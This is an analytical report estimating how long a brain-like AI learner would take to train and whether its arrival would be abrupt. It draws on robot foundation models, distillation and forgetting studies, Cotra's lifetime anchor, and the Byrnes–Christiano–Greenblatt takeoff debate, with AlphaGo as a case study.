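Robotics offers the best evidence on using pretrained components. Many robot models now start with a vision-language model, which has learned from pictures and text, and add a new network that turns its output into movements. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes one such robot model from the company Physical Intelligence. It combines Google's Gemma 3, which has four billion parameters, with a movement network of 860 million. A separate image generator, also pretrained, can give the robot a goal by drawing what the scene should look like a few seconds later.

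The researchers trained the model on recordings from many robots, then tested it on folding a shirt with a large two-armed robot that they had never recorded folding laundry. The model succeeded 80% of the time, and ten expert operators succeeded 80.6% of the time. The operators had spent an average of 375 hours controlling robots but had never folded a shirt with this one. The model also changed its grip to suit the bigger arms, grasping the cloth from directly above, although people operating the smaller robots had often tilted the gripper.

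It could do some short new tasks without practice, such as spinning a desk fan. Cooking a sweet potato in an air fryer was too long a task for it, so a person had to talk it through each step. Ai and colleagues then used those instructions, with no new recordings of movements, to train a version that generated the steps itself. This version did about as well as with live coaching.

Even so, Bagaria, Chen and colleagues (2026) write in *Rho* that existing robot models still rarely succeed at unseen tasks without practice. Their own model, from Microsoft Research, gets an extra stage of training on many tasks with the particular robot it will control. In simulation, after training on 45 tasks at this stage, it needed half as many demonstrations of five new tasks as a version that had skipped the stage. On a real robot, it plugged an adapter into a power strip in 18 of 30 attempts without the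 extra stage and in 26 of 30 after two passes through about 280 hours of recordings. General knowledge of objects evidently doesn't teach a robot how far its own arms reach, and a brain-like learner with a body would have to discover this too, much as babies do.

*FOCA* (June 2026) pointed out that nobody had systematically tested how well leading robot models learn from only 10 to 30 demonstrations. Two reports from the robotics company Generalist suggest that robots can learn simple tasks this quickly. Generalist pretrained its GEN-1 model on more than half a million hours of recordings from devices that people wore while they worked, with no robot data. After about an hour of robot data per task, GEN-1 succeeded 99% of the time at folding boxes, packing phones and servicing robot vacuums. Its predecessor averaged 64% on these tasks, and a network with no pretraining averaged 19%. In August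 2026, Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* described a successor that can attempt a new task after one demonstration lasting a few seconds.

| Model | Task | Practice on the task | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rho | Packing a toolbox | About 150 demonstrations | 47% |
| Rho | Putting away small electronics | About 160 demonstrations | 60% |
| GEN-1 | Three factory-style tasks | About one hour | 99% |
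| GEN-1.5 | Ten short, simple tasks | One demonstration of 3–12 seconds | 59% |
| GEN-1.5 | The same ten tasks | Five minutes | 83% |
| π0.7 | Folding a shirt | None on that robot | 80% |

The tasks differ too much in difficulty for this table to rank the models, and Generalist was testing its own product. But all these robots learned new tasks with far less practice than they would have needed from scratch. Five minutes of practice changed GEN-1.5's weights by less than 0.15%, which Generalist compares to reminding the model of something it nearly knew.

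The earlier training used half a million hours of recordings, though, which is about five times the waking hours in a person's first twenty years. But thousands of people can make recordings at the same time, so an AI that starts with the pretrained component could draw on their combined experience instead of gathering its own hour by hour.

### A teacher who leaves

If engineers can't install an existing AI's contents in a new learner, they may still be able to teach the learner to behave like it. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues studied this with Atari games in *Reincarnating Reinforcement Learning* (2022). Their teacher was a program trained on 400 million frames of each game, which took a week per run. The student had only 10 million frames, plus a recording of the teacher's last million moves.

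In their method, called QDagger, the student reduces a combined error:

$$L = L_{\text{reward}} + \lambda L_{\text{copy}}$$

The first term measures how badly the student predicts future reward, and the second measures how far its choices are from the teacher's. The student first learns from the recording. It then plays for itself, and the teacher provides the choice it would have made in each situation the student reaches. During training, *λ* shrinks to zero, which it reaches after six million frames, and the student then learns only from reward.

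The student beat its teacher in 75% of runs, with a fortieth of the teacher's experience. A similar program trained on the same number of frames without a teacher reached about 39% of the teacher's score. With several older methods, the student's performance collapsed when the teacher was removed. Agarwal and colleagues suspect the cause was an inconsistency between estimates of reward learned partly by copying and those learned from reward alone.

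The student can have a different design from its teacher, which matters for a brain-like learner. A larger and more modern network overtook its teacher within five million frames. It played nearly as well after 50 million frames as an untaught network of the same design did after 100 million. But students that kept copying their teacher throughout soon levelled off. In training a simulated humanoid to run, a taught student was ahead for the first ten million steps, and then an untaught one caught up.

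A program that learns well alone may still learn poorly from a teacher. For example, DrQ learned faster than another program, Rainbow, when both started from scratch with little data, but Rainbow did better with a teacher. A brain-like learner could be extremely sample-efficient and still gain little from this kind of teaching.

### Duplicating an adult

Once one brain-like learner has matched an adult, it can be copied instead of training another, which affects how much warning people would have. A 100-gigabit-per-second link could transfer a one-terabyte learner in 80 seconds, and one with Cannell's figure of 125 terabytes in under three hours.

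Copying a trained system can also preserve more than using it to teach a new one. Agarwal and colleagues tested this with a program that had trained for 40 days in a detailed simulator to steer high-altitude balloons by moving them up and down into different winds. They used it to teach students of two other designs for less than a day each. One design matched the teacher and the other surpassed it, but a direct copy of the teacher did better than both after some further training. The comparison slightly favours the copy, because its original training covered a wider region than the students' training did.

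Engineers developing a brain-like learner could save it at every stage and return to, say, its fifth subjective year if something went wrong at ten. But if they had changed the design since then, the saved contents would have to fit the new one. OpenAI kept changing the program during the ten months it spent training its *Dota 2* system, so it used what it called "surgery" to convert the trained network into certain larger ones. Agarwal and colleagues note that surgery can't convert a network into every other design. If researchers discovered a much better version of the brain's algorithm, they might have to begin again with a newborn, or use the old learner as a teacher. A learner copied from the old one or taught by it could inherit its faults.

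### Losing old skills, and losing the ability to learn

A learner that starts with pretrained knowledge has to keep it while learning more, which ordinary neural networks do badly. In 1989, Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small network to add one to other numbers and then to add two, and it quickly forgot how to add one. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. In *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, models trained first on artificial patterns also lost those skills when they were later trained on text. Mixing the patterns into the text throughout training prevented this, but it didn't significantly improve the models' language.

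Another remedy makes important weights harder to change. James Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2017), in *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks*, added a penalty to the error on the new task:

$$L = L_{\text{new}} + \sum_i k_i\,(w_i - w_i^{\text{old}})^2$$

Here $w_i$ is a weight, $w_i^{\text{old}}$ is its value after the earlier tasks, and $k_i$ increases with how much those tasks depend on the weight. With this penalty, one network learned ten Atari games in turn, but didn't play them as well as ten separate networks would have.

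Robot builders often protect the pretrained part more directly. Ai and colleagues stop the movement network's errors from changing the vision-language model, which learns from a separate, steadier training signal. In Rho's early training, one update in ten uses pictures and text instead of robot data. After further training on one set of simulated tasks, versions that began with this mixture succeeded 96.3% of the time, compared with 94.3% for versions that began with robot data alone. When people correct Rho's mistakes later, the main networks stay frozen and only a small added module learns, sometimes from as few as 15 corrected attempts. Researchers are still looking for better methods, and *FAN* (2026), which addresses the same problem in robot models, cites at least six other papers on it from the same year.

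Networks can also lose the ability to learn new things, whether or not they remember the old ones. In *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues (2024) trained a network on thousands of tasks in sequence, each to tell two kinds of picture apart. Its accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the same as a much simpler network with no hidden layers. Many of its units had stopped responding to anything, and its weights had grown large, which made them slow to change. The researchers prevented most of the decline by continually resetting a few of the least useful units to random values.

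Training on even a single earlier task can impair later learning. Jordan Ash and Ryan Adams, in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training* (2020), found that image networks trained first on half of a dataset and then on all of it were less accurate on new pictures than networks trained on all of it from the start. Shrinking the weights and adding a little noise between the two stages removed most of the difference. When Agarwal and colleagues kept training one of their running humanoids past 15 million steps, it got worse, possibly for the same reason as Dohare's network.

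GEN-1.5 seems to be only a partial counterexample. Its predictions kept improving through eight months of continuous training, but its data came from the same broad mixture of human activities throughout, and its engineers changed the network along the way. For Dohare's network, each new task replaced an old one. A child's upbringing is somewhere in between, since she keeps walking and talking while she learns to read.

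A faithful copy of the brain's algorithm should avoid the worst of both problems, since people remember how to swim and can learn a language at forty. A pretrained component wouldn't share this advantage, because a different algorithm produced it. It might become steadily harder to train even while the rest of the system could still learn well.

### A part the learner can't revise

Engineers may also find that the borrowed part and the new algorithm don't work well together. Even with two ordinary networks, performance can depend on how they are connected. Bagaria and colleagues let every layer of their movement network read from the same middle layer of the vision-language model, and the robot succeeded at 67% of simulated tasks. When they connected successive layers to different layers of the vision-language model instead, success fell to about 60%. A brain-like learner might differ from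 its borrowed part in much deeper ways, such as how it represents time or uses errors to change its connections.

People can learn to interpret unfamiliar sensory signals. A cochlear implant stimulates the hearing nerve through about twenty electrodes, in place of thousands of hair cells, and many adults who lost their hearing late in life understand speech again within months. A brain-like learner could probably use a frozen vision network as a similar kind of sense organ, learning from scratch what its output means. But the learner couldn't correct the network, just as the listener's brain can't rewire the implant. If the network had never learned to distinguish ripe pears from unripe ones, more experience with pears wouldn't teach it to.

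Borrowing a pretrained vision system may save little time. Aw and colleagues' network learned many of a baby's visual skills from 132 hours of video, which a learner at 100 times human speed could watch in about 80 minutes. Installing what people learn over many years about language and one another would save more time. LLMs contain a great deal of this knowledge, but each LLM stores it across billions of weights that suit only that network. The only known way to move it into a different kind of mind is to have the new learner read what the LLM writes.

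### Would a brain gain from imitation?

Byrnes's critics think engineers will find a way to use human text. They argue that almost any kind of AI can combine learning from reward with imitation of human data, so the text that made LLMs useful would also help an early, inefficient brain-like learner. People never see trillions of words, so even if the brain makes little use of imitation, we can infer little from that about what an altered version could do with so much text.

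Byrnes, who thinks brains never learn by pure imitation, doubts that adding it to a brain-like AI would help. An LLM that sees certain words follow a question becomes more likely to produce those words itself. A person who hears a friend say something strange is more likely to ask what he means than to repeat it. Byrnes thinks a module that made her repeat it would get in the way of understanding. Predicting what her friend would say is useful, but she can do that without saying it herself. He therefore expects brain-like learners to gain a lot from watching and reading, and little or nothing from an added habit of imitation. Some of his critics reply that the distinction hardly matters if data from people speeds up learning either way.

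The Atari results give each side some support. Student networks that copied a teacher for a while and then stopped did much better than those without a teacher, but permanent copying held students back. Both teacher and student were conventional networks trained in similar ways, so the experiment can't show whether a brain-like algorithm could learn from such a teacher.

The history of Go gives Byrnes more support. The original AlphaGo began by imitating human experts, but its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started with only the rules. After 40 days of playing against itself, it won 89 of 100 games against a version that had learned from human games. That version also relied on features that people had designed, so the match doesn't isolate the effect of imitation. More importantly, AlphaGo Zero could do without human examples because it could play millions of games quickly. Trial and error would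 be much slower for a learner that had to run a hospital, so it would gain far more from copying someone who already knew how.

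## How long would training take when the shortcuts are combined?

One way to estimate a training time is to count the arithmetic a brain does while it grows up, then divide by the speed of a computer. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, called this count the lifetime anchor. It was one of six yardsticks she used to guess how much computing it would take to train transformative AI (the "TAI" of her title), meaning AI powerful enough to transform the world economy. She estimated that a brain does the equivalent of about 10<sup>15</sup> arithmetic operations a second. Growing up takes about a billion seconds, or roughly 30 subjective years, so the total is

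$$10^{15} \times 10^{9} = 10^{24} \text{ operations}$$

That is only about ten times what DeepMind used to train AlphaStar. Cotra thought it was far too little, so she raised her central estimate a thousandfold, to 10<sup>27</sup>, and even then gave the hypothesis a probability of only about 5%.

### Why Cotra doubted the lifetime anchor

Existing AI systems have needed much more experience than people do. GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens, which Cotra equated to about 100 human lifetimes of reading. Byrnes replied that a brain-like learner should be able to learn from about as little data as a person. But he did not answer Cotra's other suggestion, that babies may be born with expectations about faces, objects and language, and that supplying these to a machine might take extra computing.

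Cotra also expected slow feedback to increase the computing needed for training. Feedback on whether a model has recognised a cat can arrive within a second, but feedback on whether a research plan works may take months. Some long tasks can be split into short ones. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Holden Karnofsky gives the example of an essay, which a model can practise writing one sentence at a time. Cotra thought the lifetime anchor could hold if the important skills could be split into lessons of one to ten seconds and the model needed far less computing than a brain. Otherwise, researchers would have to make a large model learn far more efficiently than the trends of 2020 suggested. Byrnes sees no reason why trends measured on deep neural networks should apply to a different learning algorithm.

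Her other main objection was that nobody had yet trained such an AI. At 2019 prices, 10<sup>24</sup> operations cost about $10 million, and many companies could have paid that for an AI worth trillions. She therefore ruled out any total below the number of operations used to train AlphaStar and gave less weight to totals from there up to 10<sup>27</sup>. This removed about 30% of the probability she had spread over the anchor's range. Byrnes replies that companies couldn't have trained such an AI because nobody has discovered the algorithm it needs.

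He is right about that, but Cotra was answering a different question. Her 5% applies to the algorithms of 2020 and whatever researchers could add within a few years. GPT-4's training used about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, twenty times the anchor, and GPT-4 couldn't do everything an adult can. This supports Cotra's doubts about LLMs but is hardly evidence about a brain-like learner.

Byrnes makes a better case against part of the thousandfold increase. Cotra based it partly on comparisons between machines and living things. People typically use 1,000 to 100,000 times as much energy to manufacture something as nature uses to grow its counterpart. Byrnes objects that the figure of 10<sup>15</sup> operations already allows for the inefficiency of chips. He estimates that a computer working at that rate would draw 200 kilowatts, 10,000 times as much as a brain, so another factor of 1,000 would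 count the same inefficiency twice. A commenter pointed out that GPUs need about a thousandth of the power he had assumed, which makes the extra factor even harder to justify.

One commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* expects a brain-like learning algorithm to start out about 1,000 times less efficient than the brain, and doubts that engineers would close the gap quickly. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Astral Codex Ten's 2026 review of Cotra's forecast, reports that better algorithms made training about three times as efficient each year, compared with the 1.3 times Cotra had expected. At the actual rate, engineers would make up a factor of 1,000 in just over six years, instead of the 26 it would take at Cotra's rate. Those improvements were to deep learning, though, and a new algorithm might improve faster at first because nobody would have tuned it yet.

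### From 140 days to a couple of weeks

In *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"*, Byrnes calculates that the lifetime anchor would take 140 days at AlphaStar's computing rate. He seems to have combined figures from two versions of the program. He allowed 14 days for AlphaStar's training, a figure bit-tech quotes from DeepMind, but that was the training time for what DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) calls a preliminary version. The Register (2019) reports that the final version trained for 44 days on 384 of Google's TPU v3 accelerators. If those ran at a third of their peak speed of 420 trillion operations a second, they did about 2 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations. At that rate, the lifetime anchor would take 220 days, a speed-up of 50 rather than 80.

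The correction matters less than the uncertainty about how much computation the brain does. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes argues that 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second would be more than enough for a brain-like AI. That would cut the lifetime total to 10<sup>23</sup> operations, which the final AlphaStar's hardware could do in 22 days.

By 2025, he expected the next kind of AI to need even less computing, a thousandth of what developers were using to train LLMs in 2022. That is about 2 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations if GPT-4 is the standard. He also expected researchers to have at least ten H100s. An H100 can do roughly 10<sup>15</sup> low-precision operations a second, so we can calculate how long each total would take if arithmetic were the only limit.

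| Operations needed | Ten H100s | 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10<sup>22</sup> (Byrnes, 2025) | 23 days | 3 minutes |
| 10<sup>24</sup> (lifetime anchor) | 3.2 years | 2.8 hours |
| 10<sup>27</sup> (Cotra's central estimate) | 3,200 years | 116 days |

Byrnes's computing estimate therefore fits his training time of "maybe a couple weeks" fairly well. But the right-hand column also shows why arithmetic alone can't settle the question. A large data centre could do a lifetime's operations in an afternoon, but that doesn't mean it could finish the training in that time, because some of the operations have to wait for the results of others.

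In a footnote, Byrnes says that he is assuming a "100+-fold speedup" over humans. Exactly 100-fold isn't enough for two weeks.

| Experience | Time at exactly 100-fold | Speed-up needed for two weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 30 years | 3.6 months | 780 |
| 20 years | 2.4 months | 520 |

The plus sign allows for the larger numbers, but if the learner needs thirty years of experience, another factor of nearly eight has to come from somewhere. Byrnes mentions faster serial thinking, parallel copies and "various human inefficiencies" in a footnote, but doesn't say how much each contributes.

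One way to fit training into two weeks starts with a copy that thinks 100 times as fast as a person, so it would live through 3.8 subjective years in that time. Byrnes notes that the smartest fifteen-year-olds program better than most adults, so perhaps training could stop at fifteen. A fifteen-year-old has been awake for about 72,000 hours, which a learner that never slept could get through in 8.2 subjective years. Parallel copies would then have to cover slightly more than half of those 8.2 years. Stopping early and skipping sleep would together shorten training by a factor of 3.7, and pooling what the copies learn would shorten it by another factor of 2.1.

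None of these steps is absurd, but all of them have to work. A 100-fold speed-up would take less than one rack of current GPUs if Byrnes is right about how much a mind stores, but more than a 100-megawatt data centre if Cannell is right. The learner may also need some equivalent of sleep. A learner that matched a brilliant fifteen-year-old could write software, but few people would let it run a hospital.

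### Adding up the parts

Neither of Byrnes's estimates separates experience that has to come in order from experience that copies of the AI can share. The calculation below does, but it is original to this report and its inputs are guesses.

Suppose the learner needs *S* years of experience in order, *P* years that copies can divide among themselves, and *R* years in the physical world or with people, where nothing can be sped up. If it runs at speed-up factor *f*, with *N* copies pooling the shared part and *M* robots pooling the real-time part, training takes

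$$T = \frac{S}{f} + \frac{P}{fN} + \frac{R}{M}$$

Each entry in the table gives the amount of experience, how the learner gets through it, and the resulting wall-clock time.

| | No shortcut works | Middle case | Fast case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total experience | 20 years | 10 years | 4 years |
| In order | 20 years at human speed: 20 years | 4.5 years at 10-fold speed: 164 days | 2 years at 100-fold speed: 7.3 days |
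| Shared among copies | None | 4.5 years at 10-fold speed, 10 copies: 16 days | 1.9 years at 100-fold speed, 100 copies: 1.7 hours |
| In real time | None counted separately | 1 year, 10 robots: 37 days | 0.1 years, 10 robots: 3.7 days |
| **Wall-clock time** | **20 years** | **About 7 months** | **11 days** |

The middle case is meant to be cautious about hardware and mildly optimistic about everything else. One rack of current GPUs could run a one-terabyte model at slightly more than 10 times real-time speed, and ten years of experience is a little less than a twenty-year-old has had while awake. In the fast case, the learner needs only a fifth of a human's experience, about the same saving as the best current methods achieve on a fixed amount of text. This case also requires simulated worlds that run 100 times faster than real time and stay consistent for years, which nobody has built.

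The formula adds the three parts as if each had to finish before the next began. If they could all happen at once, the middle case would take as long as its slowest part, about five and a half months. But ten copies would probably learn some of the same things. If they needed twice as much experience in total as a single learner, the middle case would take 16 days longer.

Changing one assumption at a time in the middle case shows which ones matter.

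| Assumption in the middle case | Pessimistic value | Training time | Optimistic value | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years of experience in all | 200 years | 12 years | 2 years | 43 days |
| 10-fold speed | Human speed | 5 years | 100-fold | 55 days |
| 10 robots pooling | 1 robot | 18 months | 100 robots | 6 months |
| 10 copies pooling | 1 copy | 12 months | 1,000 copies | 6.6 months |

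The amount of experience needed has the largest effect on training time, which rises in direct proportion to it. It is also one of the hardest inputs to estimate, since a brain-like learner might plausibly need anything from two years to two hundred. The speed-up factor has the second-largest effect. Adding more than ten copies helps little, because in this case half the experience has to come in order and ten copies already get through the other half quickly.

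That last result depends on how much of the experience can be divided among copies. If they could share all nine years that don't have to happen in real time, the middle case would take only 69 days. This is the most important thing pooling could change, and researchers can't estimate it well without knowing the learning algorithm.

Making the machine faster helps less and less, because some of the experience has to happen in real time. In the middle case, even an infinitely fast learner with ten robots would need 37 days, or a year if the robots couldn't pool what they learned. Pooling also matters in the fast case, which needs only 876 hours of real-time experience. A learner that had to go through those hours with one body would take 44 days in all instead of 11.

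The twenty-year case is probably too long as a forecast, even if the first working version runs no faster than a person. Byrnes asks why anyone would run a year-long training when they could spend a few months speeding up the algorithm first. They might not even have to wait. Suppose engineers double the learner's speed every year and can move it to each faster version without starting again. After *t* years it has lived through

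$$\int_0^t 2^{u}\,du = \frac{2^{t}-1}{\ln 2}$$

subjective years, which reaches twenty after 3.9 years. If they couldn't move a half-trained learner, their best plan would be to wait 3.8 years and then finish the whole run in 1.4. So the learner would take twenty calendar years only if its speed hardly improved, or if most of its experience had to happen in real time.

### Runs that fail

These figures are all for one successful training run, and the first attempt to train a new kind of mind will probably fail. In 2021, Byrnes guessed that developers would need "as few as 1 or 2" full-length runs, plus many smaller studies. He gives GPT-3 as an example, believing that OpenAI trained it at full size only once, using settings worked out from smaller models, and that the result was good enough.

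GPT-3 is an encouraging example, but its circumstances were rather favourable. OpenAI had already trained two smaller models of the same general kind, and developers can see from the first hours of a run how well an LLM predicts text. The first brain-like learner would have no such predecessors, and some of its faults might not show until late in training, as when a child who seemed to be learning normally struggles with algebra because she never properly understood fractions.

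Engineers can find many problems with small trial runs, which each take little time and computing. For example, they could test a hundred designs for a tenth of an upbringing each, ten at a time. That would take as long as one full run and use as much computing as ten. But they would find only the faults that appear in the first tenth of the upbringing, and a design that learns quickly as an infant may not be the one that reasons best as an adult.

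Engineers may also be able to repair a half-trained learner, as Byrnes assumes. Suppose a fault appears 80% of the way through a run, and they trace it to something that went wrong at 60%. The whole project would take 1.2 times as long as a clean run if they went back to a copy saved at that point, or 1.8 times as long if they started again from the beginning. In the middle case, those totals are about nine months and thirteen months.

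Restarting from a saved copy saves no time if the fault was there from the beginning. A learner with badly chosen drives might have attended to the wrong things throughout its childhood, so every saved copy would have the same problem. Missing the right experience during a sensitive period could be just as hard to repair.

The table shows how long each case would take with five failed runs before the first success. The number five is arbitrary, but the resulting times show how much the length of a run matters.

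| Case | First run works | Five full runs fail first | Five faults, each costing a fifth of a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shortcut works | 20 years | 120 years | 40 years |
| Middle case | 7 months | 3.6 years | 14 months |
| Fast case | 11 days | 66 days | 22 days |

These times leave out the work between runs. If engineers took two weeks to understand each failure, the fast case with five failed runs would take 136 days rather than 66, with more time spent studying failures than training. Running several designs at once could save some of that time, but only if engineers already had several good ideas. When each new idea comes from studying the last failure, the runs have to happen one after another.

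Money would limit the number of attempts only if the algorithm were inefficient. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* estimated in 2025 that 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations cost about $200,000, and expected the price to fall to about $30,000 within five years. At the 2025 price, the lifetime anchor's 10<sup>24</sup> operations would cost about $700,000, so a small company could afford several failures. Training with Cotra's central estimate of operations would cost about $700 million, and even the largest companies would hesitate to try again after a failure.

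Training a brain-like learner would also take little computing relative to using it. Byrnes points out that raising a twenty-year-old engineer takes about twenty times as much computing as one year of her work. He contrasts this with Karnofsky's estimate of several hundred million for the same ratio, which was probably extrapolated from LLMs. If Byrnes is right, an organisation with enough hardware to run a thousand adult learners for a year could instead use it to train fifty learners from scratch to adulthood.

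Before any of these training runs could start, engineers would have to turn the first rough program into one that works well on a large machine. Byrnes guessed in 2021 that this would take three to six years, partly by analogy with deep learning, which took about seven years to get from its breakthrough in image recognition to GPT-2. A commenter replied that his team of three had done it for a different algorithm in less than a year, on an old laptop. That algorithm was evidently much smaller than a brain-like AI would be, but if Byrnes's guess is roughly right, the engineering would take longer than the training in both the middle and the fast case.

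## Would a short training period make the arrival abrupt?

Engineers could train a brain-like learner in two weeks and still take years to get from the first impressive one to a superhuman one. Suppose they have to try *n* designs in a row. Each training run takes a time *T*, and they spend a time *w* on each design working out what to change. The whole passage then takes

$$A = n\,(T + w)$$

If each design took a month of work and a two-week training run, fifty designs would take about six years. LLMs have developed roughly like this, through a long series of models that each improved on the last. If the first impressive design were also the first superhuman one, the change from impressive to superhuman would happen within a single run, in less than two weeks.

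Short training is therefore not enough for an abrupt arrival, in which the AI goes from seemingly irrelevant to superhuman in weeks or months, with little useful deployment in between. It may not be necessary either, because a learner that took twenty years to grow up could still arrive abruptly if its owners made a million copies of it the following week.

### "Maybe 0–30 person-years"

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes guesses that *n* is very small. He thinks the research separating a seemingly irrelevant brain-like AI from a superhuman one would take "maybe 0–30 person-years", which a team of fifteen could do in two years. He reads the LLM-based scenario *AI 2027* as having millions of person-years of research over the same gap. He expects crossing the gap to take two years at most, and he doesn't rule out that one training run could cross it within a week. Two years, the upper end of his forecast,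 is too slow to count as abrupt under the definition used here.

His example of a seemingly irrelevant technology is probabilistic programming, a branch of AI that most people ignore, though it has some enthusiasts and a few commercial uses. A superhuman AI, by contrast, would work things out much better and faster than people in nearly every field, though it wouldn't have to know everything already. If its training had left out cryptocurrency, it could study the subject for a day, which might be months or years of subjective time, and then understand it better than any human expert.

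Byrnes expects so little research mainly because he thinks the brain's learning algorithm is fairly simple. It has to fit in the genome, the cortex repeats a similar circuit about 100 million times, and evolution had little time to change the algorithm after humans and chimpanzees separated. Yet people with this one brain design invented farming, science and rockets. An AI with an equivalent algorithm could learn a new industry for itself, so nobody would have to do separate research for each one.

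He also thinks most of the development work comes before a brain-like AI does anything impressive. An LLM becomes useful early because it imitates human text, but a brain-like learner has to build up its own abilities. Any obstacle he can imagine between such a learner and superhuman ability would also stop it from using language or doing intellectual work that LLMs can't. Once those obstacles were overcome, engineers could give it more neurons, faster hardware or more curiosity. If they got stuck, they could search some 100,000 neuroscience papers for features of the brain they hadn't yet copied.

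This argument doesn't depend on the AI improving itself. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described the speed of AI progress as the effort people and machines put into improving AI, divided by the difficulty of improving it. Many people who expect LLMs to become superhuman quickly think improvement will get harder, but AI systems will supply an enormous amount of effort. Byrnes thinks the right algorithm would make improvement easy enough that a small group of people could do the remaining work.

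How quickly an adult-level learner becomes superhuman also depends on why its training was short. If it learned quickly because it thinks 100 times as fast as a person, it is already superhuman in speed when it matches an adult. It could then fit ten more years of study into 37 days, while a learner at ten times human speed would need a year. But if training was short because many copies shared the experience, each copy may think no faster than a person.

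### A worse version first

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher and the best-known defender of gradual change, argues in *Takeoff speeds* (2018) that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself. He concludes that somebody will build a slightly worse version of an incredibly intelligent AI first, and that this version will already transform the world. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports his testable prediction that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years requires 19% annual growth, whereas at 3% it takes 23 years. Christiano still gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

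Christiano and Byrnes could both be largely right. If LLMs made the world economy double in four years, Christiano's prediction would come true even if a brain-like learner later went from obscure to superhuman in a month. Byrnes would then be wrong mainly about how ordinary the world looked when the learner made that jump.

Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, applies similar reasoning to brain-like AI in a comment on Byrnes's post. He expects early versions to be inefficient and to need huge amounts of computing. He thinks that more than a year before anyone could train a superhuman AI on a gaming GPU, somebody would use a much larger cluster to train an AI that automates big parts of AI research. He also expects developers to combine early versions with LLMs or add imitation of human data, which would make them useful sooner. And he doubts that a simple algorithm is quick to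 perfect. A thirty-page guide could explain the core of a modern LLM, but researchers needed many years to develop one.

Byrnes responded to the last point in a July 2026 addition to his post. He thinks people exaggerate how much LLMs owe to a long series of improved algorithms. To the extent that LLMs did need those improvements, he attributes this to their reliance on data and computing, which he doesn't expect brain-like AI to share. He also challenges his critics to name an obstacle that would let the AI do impressive things but keep it from becoming superhuman during hundreds of person-years of experiments.

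Greenblatt suggests inefficiency, since engineers might have to make up a factor of 1,000 in computing. Another commenter suggests that the brain relies on, say, twenty separate innovations, each hard to discover. Evolution proceeds by small steps, so each innovation was probably useful when it appeared. An AI with only some of them might match an unskilled person, or be very expensive to run. A third commenter replies that engineers copying a finished design may add the parts in a different order. For example, a modern steam engine copied piece by piece might do nothing until the last piece was in place.

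The argument from evolution is good evidence that partial versions of the brain's algorithm can be useful, since rats and monkeys survive with them. But an ability that helps a rat may be worthless to a company that can rent an LLM. The algorithm could therefore improve gradually for years while most people paid no attention, though Byrnes accepts that early brain-like AI might make money in areas such as robotics.

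Large data centres could help either side's prediction come true. *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), an Astral Codex Ten essay, notes that ChatGPT appeared five years after the invention of the transformer, the network design behind LLMs, and that companies spent most of that time scaling up. They now have the computing power, so a company willing to bet on a new design could train it at the size of a human brain almost immediately. The essay still expects progress to continue at its old rate, because it predicts that companies will turn to new designs only when LLMs stop improving. Large data centres would let an inefficient early version work sooner, as Greenblatt expects, but they would also let its owners scale it up enormously as soon as it worked well.

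### From random moves to world champion

Byrnes and Greenblatt both use game-playing programs as evidence. Go is a useful case because researchers worked on it for decades before one program learned it from scratch in days. Silver and Hassabis (2017) report in *AlphaGo Zero* that after three days of training, the program won all 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol.

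Tom's Hardware's *AlphaGo Zero Learns To Play Go From Scratch With No Human Data* and Discover's *The AI That Dominated Humans in Go Is Already Obsolete* describe some of the stages in between. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017) gives ratings on the Elo scale, where a player rated 200 points higher wins about three games in four. Greenblatt read the 15-hour and 40-hour ratings from a graph.

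| Time in training | Level of play |
|---|---|
| Start | Random |
| 3 hours | Human amateur, mainly trying to capture stones |
| 15 hours | Elo 2,400, about the 1,000th-best human |
| 36 hours | Ready to overtake the version that beat Lee Sedol |
| 40 hours | Elo 4,000, somewhat better than the best human |
| 21 days | Level with Master, which beat the world number one |
| 40 days | Elo 5,185 |

The program took only 25 hours to go from the level of the thousandth-best human to better than any human. By the Elo formula, a player who is *d* points ahead has an expected score of $1/(1+10^{-d/400})$ per game. The program at 40 hours was 1,600 points ahead of its 15-hour self, so it should win 9,999 of every 10,000 games between them. Greenblatt warns that progress within one run can look misleadingly fast, partly because the best network size for reaching a modest level differs from the best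 size for reaching a high one. The 40-day version used a larger network than the three-day version.

Computer Go as a whole took 48 years to cover this range. In 1968, Albert Zobrist wrote a program that could beat only novices. By 2013, a program called Crazy Stone could beat a professional who gave it a four-stone head start. AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, in October 2015 and Lee Sedol in March 2016. Weaker programs came first, as Christiano would expect, and people bought some of them to play against.

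The last part of that history was much quicker. On Silver and Hassabis's chart, Crazy Stone has about 1,900 points and the AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui, a minor professional, has about 3,100. AlphaGo went from beating Fan Hui to beating Lee Sedol in only five months. The public had about six weeks' notice, because DeepMind kept the Fan Hui match secret until January. Progress that has been gradual can therefore end abruptly for everyone outside the laboratory.

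Greenblatt's expectation about scale also fits this history. The version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui was the first program to beat a professional on equal terms, and it was also the least efficient version. It ran on 176 GPUs, while AlphaGo Zero played on four of Google's TPU chips two years later.

AlphaGo Zero's rapid training changed little outside DeepMind, because Go programs had already surpassed people when it appeared. Byrnes compares LLMs to the older Go programs and brain-like AI to AlphaGo and its successors, though he calls the analogy imperfect. Greenblatt replies that, by this analogy, LLMs would automate a substantial share of human work before brain-like AI overtook the best people. In that scenario, superhuman AI would not arrive in an unprepared world.

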